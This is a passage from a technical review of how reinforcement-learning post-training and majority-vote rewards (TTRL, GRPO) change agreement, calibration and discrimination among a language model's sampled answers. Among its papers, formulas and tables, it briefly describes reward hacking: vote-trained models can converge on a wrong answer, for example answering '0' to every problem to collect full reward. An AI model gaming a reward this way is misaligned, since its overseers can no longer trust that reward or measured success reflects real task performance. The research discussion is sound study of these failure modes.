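Another answer is that pass@k counts base models' lucky guesses as successes. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would have a 64% chance of finding the right one in 1,024 attempts. A stricter metric, CoT-pass@k, counts an attempt only if the written reasoning is also valid. Tu and colleagues report that it often shows larger gains from RLVR than the answer-only version, though they caution that the written reasoning need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lucky guesses matter less for voting than for claims about reasoning ability, because a right answer that appears once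 in a thousand samples hardly ever wins a vote.

For agreement, pass@k has a more basic limitation. If a model answers a question correctly with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k,$$

and nothing in this formula depends on how the wrong answers are distributed. Take a question with p = 0.1. One model puts the other 90% of its samples on a single wrong answer, while another spreads them over 18 wrong answers at 5% each. Both have the same pass@k for every k. With many samples, though, the first model returns a wrong answer with a 90% vote share, and the second returns the right answer with a 10% share. A fall in pass@k at large k shows that right answers have become rare or vanished on some questions. It doesn't show what replaced them.

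Conversely, a right answer that was already losing the vote can drop from 2% of the samples to almost none, which lowers pass@256 a lot but doesn't change the result of the vote. The crossing therefore matters to anyone who relies on plurality answers only because it is a sign that the trained model explores less.

### Training past the point of improvement

Chen and colleagues offer a third answer to Yue and co-authors, which also helps explain when agreement rises for no good reason. They argue that most updates in a standard run go to questions the model can already solve. In their run, the share of training questions with at least seven right responses out of eight rose from 16.0% to 64.3%. They call what happened after the fifth epoch overtraining. Accuracy on the training questions kept rising, from 68.7% to 77.1%, but accuracy on MATH-500 stayed at around 72%. Averaged over two harder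 benchmarks, single-sample accuracy barely changed between epochs 5 and 20 (37.3% to 37.7%), while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Those last two pairs of numbers show that the average chance of a right answer barely moved, yet fewer questions had any right answer among 256 samples. Success rates on individual questions must therefore have moved apart, rising on some questions while others lost the few right answers they had. Dang and colleagues saw the same separation during supervised fine-tuning. On the questions that lost their right answers, practically every sample is now wrong. Those wrong answers may still differ from each other, but Chen and colleagues don't report the answer counts needed to check.

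Their explanation for the fall in pass@256 starts from the derivative of pass@k with respect to p, $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, which measures how much a small increase in p helps. For k = 256, this is close to zero once p is more than a few per cent. A question with one right response in eight has an estimated p of 1/8, which makes pass@256 almost exactly 1, so on their account any further update on the question can only sharpen the model. But eight responses give a rough estimate of p. A question with a true p of 0.5% yields a right response in about 4% of batches of eight, and its pass@256 is only 72%, so some updates on apparently solved questions still help.

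Two experiments support the account. In the first, the group tracked the questions that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts. A fair number became solvable early in training, but a larger number of other questions later stopped being solvable, so the gain did not show in the average. In the second, the group trained separate models on questions sorted by how many right responses the batch contained. Training only on questions with no right responses raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while training on questions with more right responses tended to lower it, and the drop grew with the number of right responses.

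Under standard GRPO, a batch without a right response has no effect. In this experiment, training on failed questions gave every wrong response a reward of −1, so each update lowered the probability of the wrong answers the model had just produced. The most common wrong answer appears most often in such batches, so it is penalized most. This should break up wrong majorities, although pass@k can't show whether it did.

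### Fewer different answers on unsolved questions

Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, compared the answers a model gives during reinforcement learning with those the starting model gives without that training. They treat a training run as one long series of samples. If GRPO draws n responses per question in each epoch, it has drawn k = nt per question after t epochs. They drew the same number from the starting model. For each set of samples, they counted the questions with at least one right answer so far and the number of different final answers per question, which they call diff@k. A checking program counts mathematically equivalent answers, such as 1/2 and 0.5, as one. The models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been through post-training, and the base version of Qwen-2.5-7B. The training questions came from MATH (7,500) and a harder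 set called DAPO (3,840).

At first, the model in training solved new questions faster than the untrained model did by repeated sampling, but it then slowed down and ended up solving fewer in total. It also produced fewer different answers, even on questions it had not yet answered correctly.

GRPO gets no training signal from a question until a sampled answer is correct, so the loss of variety on unsolved questions must have come from updates on other questions. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation. Sampled answers to a question can therefore become less varied while accuracy on it remains at zero.

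The size of the effect is uncertain for two reasons. First, whether a question counts as unsolved depends on the samples drawn so far, so the averages for the two collections can cover different questions. The model in training ends with more unsolved questions, presumably including some easier ones that the untrained model solved, and easier questions may attract fewer different answers. Second, an answer that appears once adds as much to the count of different answers as the most common answer does, so the count can fall when rare answers disappear, even if the vote share barely changes.

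The paper's figures for single batches of eight responses also suggest that wrong answers remained far from unanimous. The GRPO model gave an average of 4.8 different answers per batch on unsolved questions and 2.3 on questions it had already answered correctly at least once. If eight responses contain d different answers, the most common one can appear at most 9 − d times. Its average vote share was therefore at most 52% on unsolved questions and at most 84% on solved ones. These figures cover only trained models, so they don't show how much the share rose during training. But agreement could still separate solved from unsolved questions quite well after training.

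Kim and colleagues come closer to measuring how votes on wrong answers change. They computed the entropy of the final answers over 256 samples, before and after RLVR, and grouped the questions by how often the base model had been right. Entropy fell at every difficulty level, including on questions the base model had never solved. On the training questions in that group, the average success rate rose by only half a percentage point. Right answers can hardly account for the fall in entropy, so the wrong answers must have become more concentrated. Kim and colleagues also conclude that training on harder questions often makes the model focus on incorrect responses.

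Entropy can fall without any change in the leading answer's vote share. Suppose a wrong answer has 40% of the samples and six others have 10% each, for an entropy of 1.75. If two answers with 30% each replace the six, the entropy drops to 1.09 and the leader still has 40%. The comparison for the smaller model is also flawed, because its trained version received the questions in a different prompt format. The 3-billion-parameter model had the same format before and after training, and its entropy fell too. A direct test would take the questions with a wrong plurality answer and report that answer's vote share before and after training.

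### Token entropy, answer entropy and a model's own probabilities

Developers often monitor token entropy during reinforcement learning, since the training software computes token probabilities anyway. It is a poor guide to agreement. Wu and colleagues drew 32 responses per question from several models before and after RLVR, and measured both token entropy and the entropy of the final answers. In two cases the measures moved in opposite directions:

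| Model | Accuracy | Answer entropy | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 54.5% to 65.4% | 1.30 to 0.66 | 0.44 to 0.52 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% to 61.3% | 1.61 to 0.61 | 0.18 to 0.29 |

In these models, token entropy rose while answer entropy fell. In three other models, two called AceReason and one called Skywork, both fell. Skywork and the 7-billion-parameter AceReason model started from the same checkpoint, but Skywork has lower token entropy (0.16 against 0.23) and slightly higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50). The two measures sometimes rank models the same way. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*, a 2025 paper, compares two versions of another algorithm, GSPO, and reports that one version has higher values of both.

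The arithmetic of entropy explains how they can separate. The entropy of a whole response is the sum of the expected entropies of its tokens. Since the response determines the answer, the same total also splits into two other parts:

$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}[H_t] = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{response}\mid\text{answer}).$$

At ProRL's final average entropy of 0.52 per token, a 1,000-token solution would have a total entropy of about 520, while the entropy of the answer is 0.66. Token entropy therefore almost entirely measures variation in wording and in the route to an answer, and a small change in either can obscure any change in the entropy of the answer.

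In every comparison Wu and colleagues made, answer entropy fell and accuracy rose. This makes their averages hard to interpret here, because more right answers would lower entropy even if the wrong ones stayed as scattered as before. They also count all unfinished responses as the same answer, so a change in how often the model reaches its length limit affects the measured entropy.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B using GRPO, with extended thinking turned off, and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end the model was almost equally confident in all its answers.

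This confidence is the probability that the model assigns to a single response, not a vote share. Ma and colleagues give a formula that multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens in the response. For a solution of 1,000 tokens, the product would reach 0.88 only if the average token had a probability of 0.9999, so they probably averaged over tokens in some way. Either way, the measure is closely related to token entropy, and Wu and colleagues found that such measures can diverge from agreement among answers in the models they tested.

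Ma and colleagues also report that overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. They measure it by positive calibration error, which includes only the confidence bins where average confidence exceeds accuracy. These bins can contain many right answers, so the measure is not the confidence of wrong answers. The paper's text gives both values as results for AIME 2024, but in its results table they are averages over five maths benchmarks. On AIME 2024 alone, the measure rose from 0.431 to 0.505. As defined in the paper, positive calibration error adds up only some of the terms of expected calibration error (ECE), so it can't exceed ECE. But the trained model's ECE on AIME 2024 is 0.370, lower than its positive calibration error of 0.505. Presumably the group divided by the number of responses in the overconfident bins rather than by the total number of responses.

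The same table shows more mixed results than the headline numbers. Averaged across its five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 49% to 60% after RLVR. ECE fell from 0.31 to 0.26 because accuracy rose by more than confidence did, so by this measure confidence matched accuracy better on average. But confidence became slightly worse at telling right responses from wrong ones, as AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.75, declining on four benchmarks and rising slightly on the fifth. (These averages are calculated from the table's rows, which don't match the paper's printed averages for the base model's AUROC and the trained model's ECE.)

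Models trained with reinforcement learning state better-calibrated confidence in some comparisons and worse in others. Tu and colleagues compared models on factual questions that all models in a group had tried to answer. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained with reinforcement learning, has a lower ECE than the earlier DeepSeek-V3 (0.317 against 0.496). Among versions of Qwen2.5-14B, the one trained with reinforcement learning for reasoning has a higher ECE than the ordinary chat version (0.684 against 0.598). But a version that had only supervised fine-tuning on R1's solutions has an ECE of 0.692, so reinforcement learning can't be the only cause. All the reasoning models declined far fewer questions. R1 left 81 unanswered, compared with 480 for DeepSeek-V3. This affects votes because a sample that would have been "I don't know" now counts towards some answer.

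## Training that rewards agreement itself

In RLVR, the checker penalizes wrong answers to training questions, even common ones. Some developers have no answer key and instead treat the model's most common answer as correct, so training directly increases agreement among its samples.

### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, the best-known method of this kind. It takes questions without answers and repeats four steps:

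1. Sample N responses to each question from the current model.
2. Take the plurality answer as the label.
3. Give a reward of 1 to every response whose answer matches the label and 0 to the rest.
4. Update the model by reinforcement learning, then return to step 1 with the updated model, whose votes may produce different labels.

TTRL normally trains on the test questions, which is possible because it doesn't use their answers. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) reports that TTRL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample vote on MATH-500 from 66.4% to 85.2%. Averaged over AIME 2024, MATH-500 and the competition set AMC, the accuracy of the model's greedy answers rose from 35.3% to 65.0%. A version of the same model trained with an answer key reached 62.0%, but it was trained on other questions, so the comparison favours TTRL.

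The trained model's accuracy can also exceed the starting model's maj@n, which is the accuracy of the initial labels. If the model simply converged on its initial plurality answer to every question, its accuracy would stop at that level. Accuracy can rise further only if some plurality answers change from wrong to right, so the model must be learning something from one question that helps with another.

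### The push towards unanimity

GRPO turns rewards into update weights, called advantages, by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by its standard deviation. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *JURY-RL*, give the formula, which also has a small constant in the denominator to prevent division by zero. With a vote share of v, the average reward is v and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{v(1-v)}$. Ignoring the constant, the advantages are

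$$A_{\text{agree}}=\frac{1-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}}=\sqrt{\frac{1-v}{v}},\qquad A_{\text{dissent}}=\frac{-v}{\sqrt{v(1-v)}}=-\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

| Vote share | Each agreeing sample | Each dissenting sample |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +1.53 | −0.65 |
| 0.5 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | +0.33 | −3.00 |
| 0.99 | +0.10 | −9.95 |

Suppose 90% of the samples give the same wrong answer and 10% give the right one. The vote reward then gives each right response an advantage of −3 and each wrong one +0.33. Rewards based on an answer key would give +3 and −0.33 instead, so the vote reward exactly reverses the correct update.

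For a simple softmax policy over answers, the kind Lochab and colleagues used, these weights imply a steady drift. Take another answer with probability p, and assume the batch has the same proportions as the model's probabilities. The log of the ratio between the plurality answer and this one changes at each step in proportion to

$$\sqrt{v(1-v)}+p\sqrt{\frac{v}{1-v}}.$$

Both terms are positive, and neither depends on which answer is right, so the vote share rises towards 1. Once all the samples agree, the advantages are zero, so if the answer is wrong, only updates from other questions can change it.

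*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2025) includes a proposition about model collapse. If training rewards responses for matching the most common answer among the model's samples, gradient ascent on the RLHF objective takes the probability of the model's most probable answer to 1. If that answer is wrong, the result is reward hacking, in which the model collects reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In the paper's extreme example, a model that answers "0" to every maths problem would earn the full reward.

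A KL penalty keeps the limit below 1, but only slightly in practice. If the label stays fixed and the penalty has weight 0.1, the closed-form optimum raises an answer's share of the samples from 30% to 99.99%.

The sampled plurality can also differ from y*. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this sampling error from the case where y* itself is wrong. Drawing more samples reduces only the sampling error. When two answers have probabilities of 55% and 45%, a vote among nine samples picks the less likely one 38% of the time, so chance could decide which answer training favours. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that the vote also discards everything about the distribution except its leading answer, so a correct second-place answer with 40% of the samples gets the same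 reward as a wrong answer that appears only once.

The proposition's biggest simplification, as with the toy policy and the bandit, is that it treats each question in isolation.

### Why wrong labels can cancel out

Wilson and colleagues argue for looking at the update from a whole batch. They measured how much of the change in a model's output on a question comes from that question's own gradient. The share was below 0.4% for two Qwen3 models with 64 to 128 questions per batch, and 0.83% for a small Llama model with 64 questions per batch. A wrong label therefore hardly changes the model's output on its own question. Wrong labels do damage only if the errors from many questions push the weights in a common direction.

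Whether they do depends on how the gradients add up. For B vectors with root-mean-square length s and average pairwise alignment ρ,

$$\Bigl\|\sum_i v_i\Bigr\|^2=B\,s^2\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr).$$

In Qwen3-4B-Base, ρ was about 0.022 for gradients computed with the answer key on questions where the plurality answer was right. On questions where the plurality answer was wrong, ρ was about 0.0002 for the errors that the vote reward introduced, no higher than for a random reward. By the formula, 256 vectors of length 1 add up to a vector of length about 41 in the first case and 16 in the second, so the useful signal accumulates over the batch while the errors mostly cancel.

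The group then compared update directions on five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Two updates computed with the answer key from different halves of the questions had a cosine similarity of only 0.37 to 0.84, because much of what each question contributes is specific to that question. Updates computed from votes were about as similar to key-based updates as the key-based updates were to each other. After correction for this sampling noise, the estimated cosine similarity between vote-based and key-based updates was 1 within the margin of error on every model.

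A further test compared random and systematic label errors at the same error rate. When the researchers flipped 20% of the correct/incorrect labels at random, the corrected cosine stayed at 1.01. It dropped to 0.29 when they flipped the same fraction by a shared rule, choosing the longest correct responses and the shortest incorrect ones. With 31% flipped by this rule, the cosine was negative, meaning the update pointed away from the correct one.

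They also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same questions in the same order, once with votes and once with the answer key. Each step used 256 questions and 16 responses per question. These are the results on MATH-500 after 20 steps, as gains over the starting model in percentage points:

| Reward | Single sample | 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality answer | +23.7 | +2.6 |
| Answer key | +26.2 | +9.9 |

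Training on the votes improved the model's single-attempt accuracy nearly as much, but improved its plurality answers much less. Among the 134 hardest problems, 66 had a wrong plurality answer before training, and 13 of those (20%) had a right one afterwards. Between two halves of the same model's samples, the same change occurred 7% of the time. Three of the 68 right plurality answers became wrong, which is within sampling noise. These problems were supposed to be excluded from the training set, and the three overlaps the group found hardly affect the result, so the corrections came from what the model learned on other questions.

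### Runs that collapsed

Chen, Fu and colleagues trained three models on the 7,500 MATH training problems, with 128 problems per batch and eight responses per problem. Under a plain vote reward, Qwen3-1.7B-Base quickly came to give a single dominant answer to each question. Its average accuracy over nine benchmarks still rose from 24.0% to 32.6%, compared with 35.6% when it was trained with an answer key.

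Their own method, JURY-RL, rewards the plurality answer only if a proof in Lean, a formal proof checker, confirms it. If no proof is found, it penalizes the plurality answer and distributes small rewards and penalties among the others. The confirmations are sometimes wrong (their precision is 84.5%), partly because the software can mistranslate a problem into Lean. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B, including a variant that still rewards the plurality answer when no proof is found.

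| Training | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4% | 22.4% | 49.2% | 71.0% |
| Answer key | 18.3% | 46.5% | 75.1% | 90.8% |
| Vote reward | 11.3% | 38.7% | 71.0% | 90.5% |
| Vote reward when no proof is found | 0.0% | 14.8% | 51.4% | 90.5% |
| JURY-RL | 13.8% | 47.3% | 75.7% | 90.4% |

In the variant, performance on hard problems collapsed while GSM8K performance held up. This fits the theory, because the plurality answer is usually right on easy questions, so the vote usually rewards the same answer an answer key would. Chen, Fu and colleagues conclude that rewarding unverified majorities speeds up collapse. But the variant rewards the plurality answer whether or not Lean confirms it, so under the paper's equations it is identical to the plain vote reward. Unless the code differs from the equations, the two rows are two runs of one method, and the gap between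 them is random variation. The smaller Qwen model shows a similar gap, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scores almost the same in both.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, also found that outcomes vary between runs. They trained Qwen3-8B with a vote reward for up to three rounds of about 250 questions, using three random seeds. In the runs evaluated on AIME problems, all three models ended up repeating themselves endlessly, one after the first round, one after the second and one after the third. The votes were right on 77% to 78% of the questions at the start, so wrong labels can't be the whole explanation. Models given the same kind of training but evaluated on easier problems did not collapse.

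*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat and co-authors, 2025) is the usual citation for vote-trained models that improve and then collapse. Wilson and colleagues read approximate final MATH-500 scores off one of its charts, and all four models finished above their starting points. Three of them achieved between 76% and 100% of the gain that training with an answer key produced. The fourth, Qwen3-14B-Base, achieved 55% of that gain, finishing at 71% compared with 86.5% when trained with an answer key. Zhang and colleagues also describe a collapse in their training curves for the vote reward, but in their results table Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct scores 67.8% on MATH-500 with TTRL, which uses that reward, slightly above the 67.4% it scores with GRPO and an answer key.

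These findings mostly don't conflict with Wilson and colleagues' claim, which is only that votes and an answer key give the same expected update at a given moment. Their training runs lasted 26 steps and used fewer than 6,700 questions from a pool of 29,000, so none had to be repeated. Even so, over the nine steps they examined, the errors accumulated slightly faster than independent errors would, and the vote-trained model's entropy rose sharply after step 15, a rise they don't explain. They expect vote rewards to fail when a model returns to the same questions until the errors build up, or when the same misconception affects many questions.

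TTRL on a small test set nearly meets the first of these conditions. AIME 2024 has only 30 questions, and in small batches each question has more influence on its own answer. With eight questions per batch, a question's own gradient accounted for 3% and 10% of the change in two Qwen3 models and 30% in the small Llama model. But the length of training can't explain every collapse, because one of the runs by Xu and colleagues collapsed after a single round. Their training method had no clipping, a standard limit on the size of an update, which may have made it less stable.

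### Agreement as evidence after vote training

If vote training reached its limit, the model's samples would all agree on every question. Vote share would then be 1 for every question, so its AUROC would be 0.5 and its calibration error would equal the error rate. The runs with usable measurements stopped well short of that limit.

Wilson and colleagues tracked the difference between average vote reward and average accuracy on the training questions. The two are equal on questions where the plurality answer is right, so the difference comes entirely from questions where that answer is wrong, and measures how far it leads the right one. The difference grew from 0.09 to 0.15 during training with the vote reward. The plurality answer was wrong on about 65% of the questions, so its average lead on those grew from roughly 14 points to 23. Wrong answers were gaining votes but were still far from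 unanimous. The plurality answers used as labels had hardly improved by step 20, when the current model's were right on 35% of the questions and the untrained model's on 33% of the same questions.

In the run with an answer key, the difference stayed between 0.09 and 0.10, although agreement rose there too. The average vote share went from 38% to 55% of the responses with a readable answer, while the plurality answer was right on 34% of questions in the first step and 37% in the last. The average vote share therefore exceeded accuracy by about 18 points at the end, up from 4 at the start. Discrimination may have held up or even improved, since the wrong answers' lead over the right ones did not grow. That lead grew with the vote reward, which is a worse sign for discrimination, though an average of this kind is not conclusive.

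In one of the collapsing runs by Xu and colleagues, the average vote share on the training questions rose from 78% to 86% and the accuracy of the plurality answer rose from 77.9% to 85.1%, so the two stayed nearly equal on average. Over the same period, the proportion of evaluation responses cut off at the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, a failure that someone tracking only agreement would have missed.

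A direct test of discrimination would compare the AUROC of vote share before and after vote training, on questions the model was not trained on. On the training questions, a high vote share is partly a sign that the training worked. A developer who uses TTRL on a test set can avoid this problem by saving the vote shares from before training and using them as the confidence estimate wherever the plurality answer is unchanged.

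## Base and tuned models compared against correct answers

The most direct test of whether post-training makes agreement less trustworthy is to sample a base model and its tuned version on the same questions and check both against an answer key. In such tests, base models' vote shares are better calibrated than tuned models' on short answers, but neither kind of model is well calibrated on step-by-step mathematics, where developers use voting most. Agreement seems to rank right answers above wrong ones about equally well before and after tuning, but the evidence for this is thinner and comes mostly from one older model family, Llama 2.

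### Calibration of vote shares

In the largest comparison, Nakkiran and colleagues tested their theory with more than 650 evaluations of base and tuned models. The models had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and came mainly from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families. The questions came from GSM8K, OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition-level maths problems), TriviaQA, and SimpleQA (factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). All four sets have open-ended answers, so samples rarely agree by chance.

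Each prompt contained five example questions with answers in one of three styles: a word or phrase, a full sentence, or (for maths only) step-by-step reasoning. The group drew 50 responses per question at temperature 1, on up to 10,000 questions per dataset. A program pulled the final answer out of short and step-by-step maths responses. A language model, Qwen3-14B, extracted it from full sentences, and on the two factual sets it also judged which answers meant the same. The group then compared the vote share of the plurality answer with its accuracy and summarized the gap as smECE. The results depend on both the training and the style of response:

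| Style of response | Base models | Tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| Word or phrase | Calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Full sentence | Calibrated | Often overconfident |
| Step by step, GSM8K | Underconfident | Underconfident |
| Step by step, OpenMathInstruct-2 | Underconfident | Overconfident |

The first two rows are strong evidence that base models are well calibrated when they answer briefly. This held for nearly every base model, on mathematics as well as trivia, and even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. Calibration error had no visible relation to accuracy among these models, so their good calibration is not a side effect of being weak or strong at the task.

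Accuracy matters more for tuned models, because an overconfident model's calibration error can't exceed its error rate. A model reaches that limit if it gives the same answer to a question in every sample. Its calibration error would then be 0.05 on a dataset where it is right 95% of the time and 0.90 on one where it is right 10% of the time. Repeating the same answer could therefore explain both large calibration errors on SimpleQA and small ones on GSM8K. Nakkiran and colleagues plotted this limit and found little other relation between accuracy and calibration error among overconfident models.

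Most of these tuned models had been through several kinds of post-training, so their averages can't show which kind worsened calibration. To separate them, the group compared three models from a single lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with SFT only, and a version with SFT followed by DPO. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. The theory predicts this, since SFT keeps the cross-entropy loss and DPO does not. But this is only one lineage of 7-billion-parameter models, and its SFT was ordinary instruction tuning. The result is only weak evidence about the long runs of SFT on worked solutions that produce reasoning models, where Dang and colleagues saw samples concentrate on one guess per question. The experiments include no equivalent comparison for RLVR.

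### Why step-by-step answers come out differently

In the bottom half of the table, base models' plurality answers on GSM8K are nearly always right despite their low vote shares. Using those shares as probabilities would therefore underestimate how often the answers are correct, and accepting only answers with a share above 70% would discard many correct ones.

A made-up example shows how this can happen, and why tuning might push the two datasets in different directions. Suppose a solution takes ten steps, and each step has a 5% chance of a random slip that leads to an arbitrary wrong answer. Then $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%, of the samples avoid any slip and reach the same answer. If the model understands every problem, its plurality answers are all right, so its vote shares are 40 points too low. Now suppose that on a harder dataset it misunderstands one problem in five, in the same way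 every time. Its vote shares are still about 60%, but only 80% of its plurality answers are right, so its vote shares are 20 points too low.

If tuning reduces the chance of a slip to 1% per step without improving the model's understanding, vote shares rise to about 90% on both sets. That is 10 points below accuracy on the easier set, a smaller gap than before tuning, and 10 points above accuracy on the harder set. The model was underconfident on both sets before tuning, and afterwards it is underconfident on the easier one and overconfident on the harder one, as in the table. Real models surely differ from this example in many ways, but it shows that higher agreement can bring vote shares closer to accuracy on one set of problems and raise them above it on another.

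Temperature probably matters here too. The lower temperatures that Wang and colleagues used for self-consistency should also reduce random slips, so base models may be less underconfident in ordinary use than in this experiment, and could even be overconfident on hard problems.

To explain the difference between short and step-by-step answers, the group used GSM8K problems to test whether a model with an adapter can predict its own answers. They trained a separate adapter for each response style on each of five Qwen2.5 base models, which ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Calibration error was low where the adapter's predictions were close to the model's actual distribution of answers.

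That correlation rests on 15 points, and most of the points with poor predictions are the step-by-step runs, so it partly reflects the same difference it is supposed to explain. The smallest model, with 0.5 billion parameters, is more interesting because both the adapter's predictions and the calibration were poor when it answered in full sentences, without long reasoning. The theory explains this exception, which a simple rule that reasoning breaks calibration would miss.

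### Token probabilities and stated confidence

The claim that tuning harms calibration predates these experiments. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and co-authors, 2022) and OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) looked at the probability a model gives to the token that names an option in a multiple-choice question. Nakkiran and colleagues cite both for the finding that RLHF often harms this kind of calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu and co-authors, 2023) identified instruction tuning and synthetic training data as the main causes. These findings don't establish how vote shares behave on open-ended questions, and the two measures differ in at least one respect. Earlier studies found that larger models were better calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but Nakkiran and colleagues found no such trend in base models' vote shares.

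Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, also measured token probabilities and stated confidence rather than agreement among samples. But one of their experiments comes close to measuring agreement, because when a model answers with a single letter, that letter's probability is the share of samples that would choose it at temperature 1, given enough samples. They compared six pairs of base and tuned models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge in 57 subjects.

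Each tuned model was run twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with the chat template, the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies. This separates the effect of training from the effect of the format. The last column of this table gives the calibration error each tuned model would have if it always put all its probability on one option, calculated from its accuracy with the chat template.

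| Model | Base, ECE | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | If always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |

On average, tuning added 0.13 to the calibration error and the chat template added another 0.03, so the template explains only a small part of the gap. Accuracy also rose, by 3.7 points with tuning and another 1.1 with the template, so the tuned models were miscalibrated even though they had less room to be overconfident.

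(The paper describes its scores as covering all four options, but that can't be right for the smaller Gemma model. Its Brier score, the mean squared gap between confidence and outcome, is 0.416. Averaged over four options, a model with its accuracy could not score above about 0.35. The numbers do fit confidence in the top option alone, which is the quantity that corresponds to a vote share.)

By this measure, the families differ a lot. The tuned Llama models have about half the error of a model that is always certain, Qwen3 has more than four fifths, and Gemma 3 has nearly all of it. The smaller Gemma model gives almost 100% probability to its chosen letter whether it is right or wrong, and it is wrong on 42% of questions. Ten one-letter answers sampled from that model would agree nearly every time, so a user would learn almost nothing from their agreement. Samples from the Llama models would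 still disagree on many questions.

Most of the runs probably used only 285 questions, since fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the paper's table are exact multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would usually show an ECE of several hundredths by chance, so the base models may be better calibrated than their scores indicate. Chance can't account for the largest gaps in the tuned models, though the increases for Llama 3.1 70B are less certain.

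The researchers also asked the models for their confidence directly. In one method, called P(True), the model reads a question with a proposed answer, and the probability it gives to the word "true" serves as its confidence. Tuned models were again worse. With the chat template, the average ECE was 0.29 for tuned models and 0.10 for base models. When the models stated a percentage instead, the averages were 0.61 and 0.39. All the tuned models were more confident in an answer that appeared in their own turn than in the same answer from the user, a tendency the paper calls ownership bias.

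A model's stated confidences in the different answers to a question can add up to more than 100%, whereas vote shares always add up to 100%. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked about each of the four options separately, presenting each as the model's own answer, the confidences for a single question added up to between about 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. Poor calibration in a model's stated confidence is therefore weak evidence about how often its samples agree.

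### Whether agreement still ranks answers correctly

Good calibration doesn't guarantee good discrimination. As a reference point, a perfectly calibrated model whose vote shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1 has an AUROC of 0.83, meaning that the right answer has the higher vote share in five out of six pairs of one right and one wrong answer.

In *Uncertainty-Based Abstention in LLMs Improves Safety and Reduces Hallucinations*, Tomani, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) compared Llama 2 base models with their RLHF versions. With the 70-billion-parameter models, RLHF reduced both the entropy and the number of different meanings among the samples. However, some AUROCs rose and others fell. The table gives them for semantic entropy and for the probability of a single response, with averages calculated from the rows.

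| Dataset | Semantic entropy, base | Semantic entropy, RLHF | Single response, base | Single response, RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| SciQA (science) | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
| CoQA (questions on a passage) | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| StrategyQA (yes or no) | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| GSM8K | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Average | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.67 |

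Tomani and colleagues conclude that RLHF preserves the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The average for semantic entropy supports this, but it includes a gain of 0.11 on StrategyQA and an equal loss on CoQA, so a developer can't assume that tuning will make no difference for a particular application.

The improvement is much clearer in the single-response columns. Before tuning, a response's probability was little better than a coin flip at indicating whether the response was right. A plausible reason is that a base model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so a correct response can be improbable because its wording is unusual. RLHF narrows the range of wordings, which removes some of that noise. The probability of a single response can therefore become more informative after tuning even if agreement among several responses does not.

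The semantic entropy in this paper isn't a pure measure of agreement either. Its formula averages $-\log p(c\mid x)$ over the clusters, without weighting each by its probability. If all samples fall into one cluster, the score is $-\log p(c\mid x)$ for that cluster, which still varies from question to question with the probabilities of the sampled responses. In another of the paper's experiments, the score averaged about 7 for the tuned model and 10 for the base model. A true entropy of 7 would require more than a thousand equally likely meanings. The scores therefore depend heavily on token probabilities and could separate right answers from wrong ones even when all the samples agree.

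The GSM8K results are also weak evidence. An AUROC below 0.5 means that semantic entropy was slightly higher for right answers than for wrong ones, but Wang and colleagues found that vote share and accuracy were highly correlated on the same dataset. The clustering is a likely cause, because the entailment model that sorts responses by meaning is better suited to short factual statements than to worked solutions, a problem that voting on final numbers avoids.

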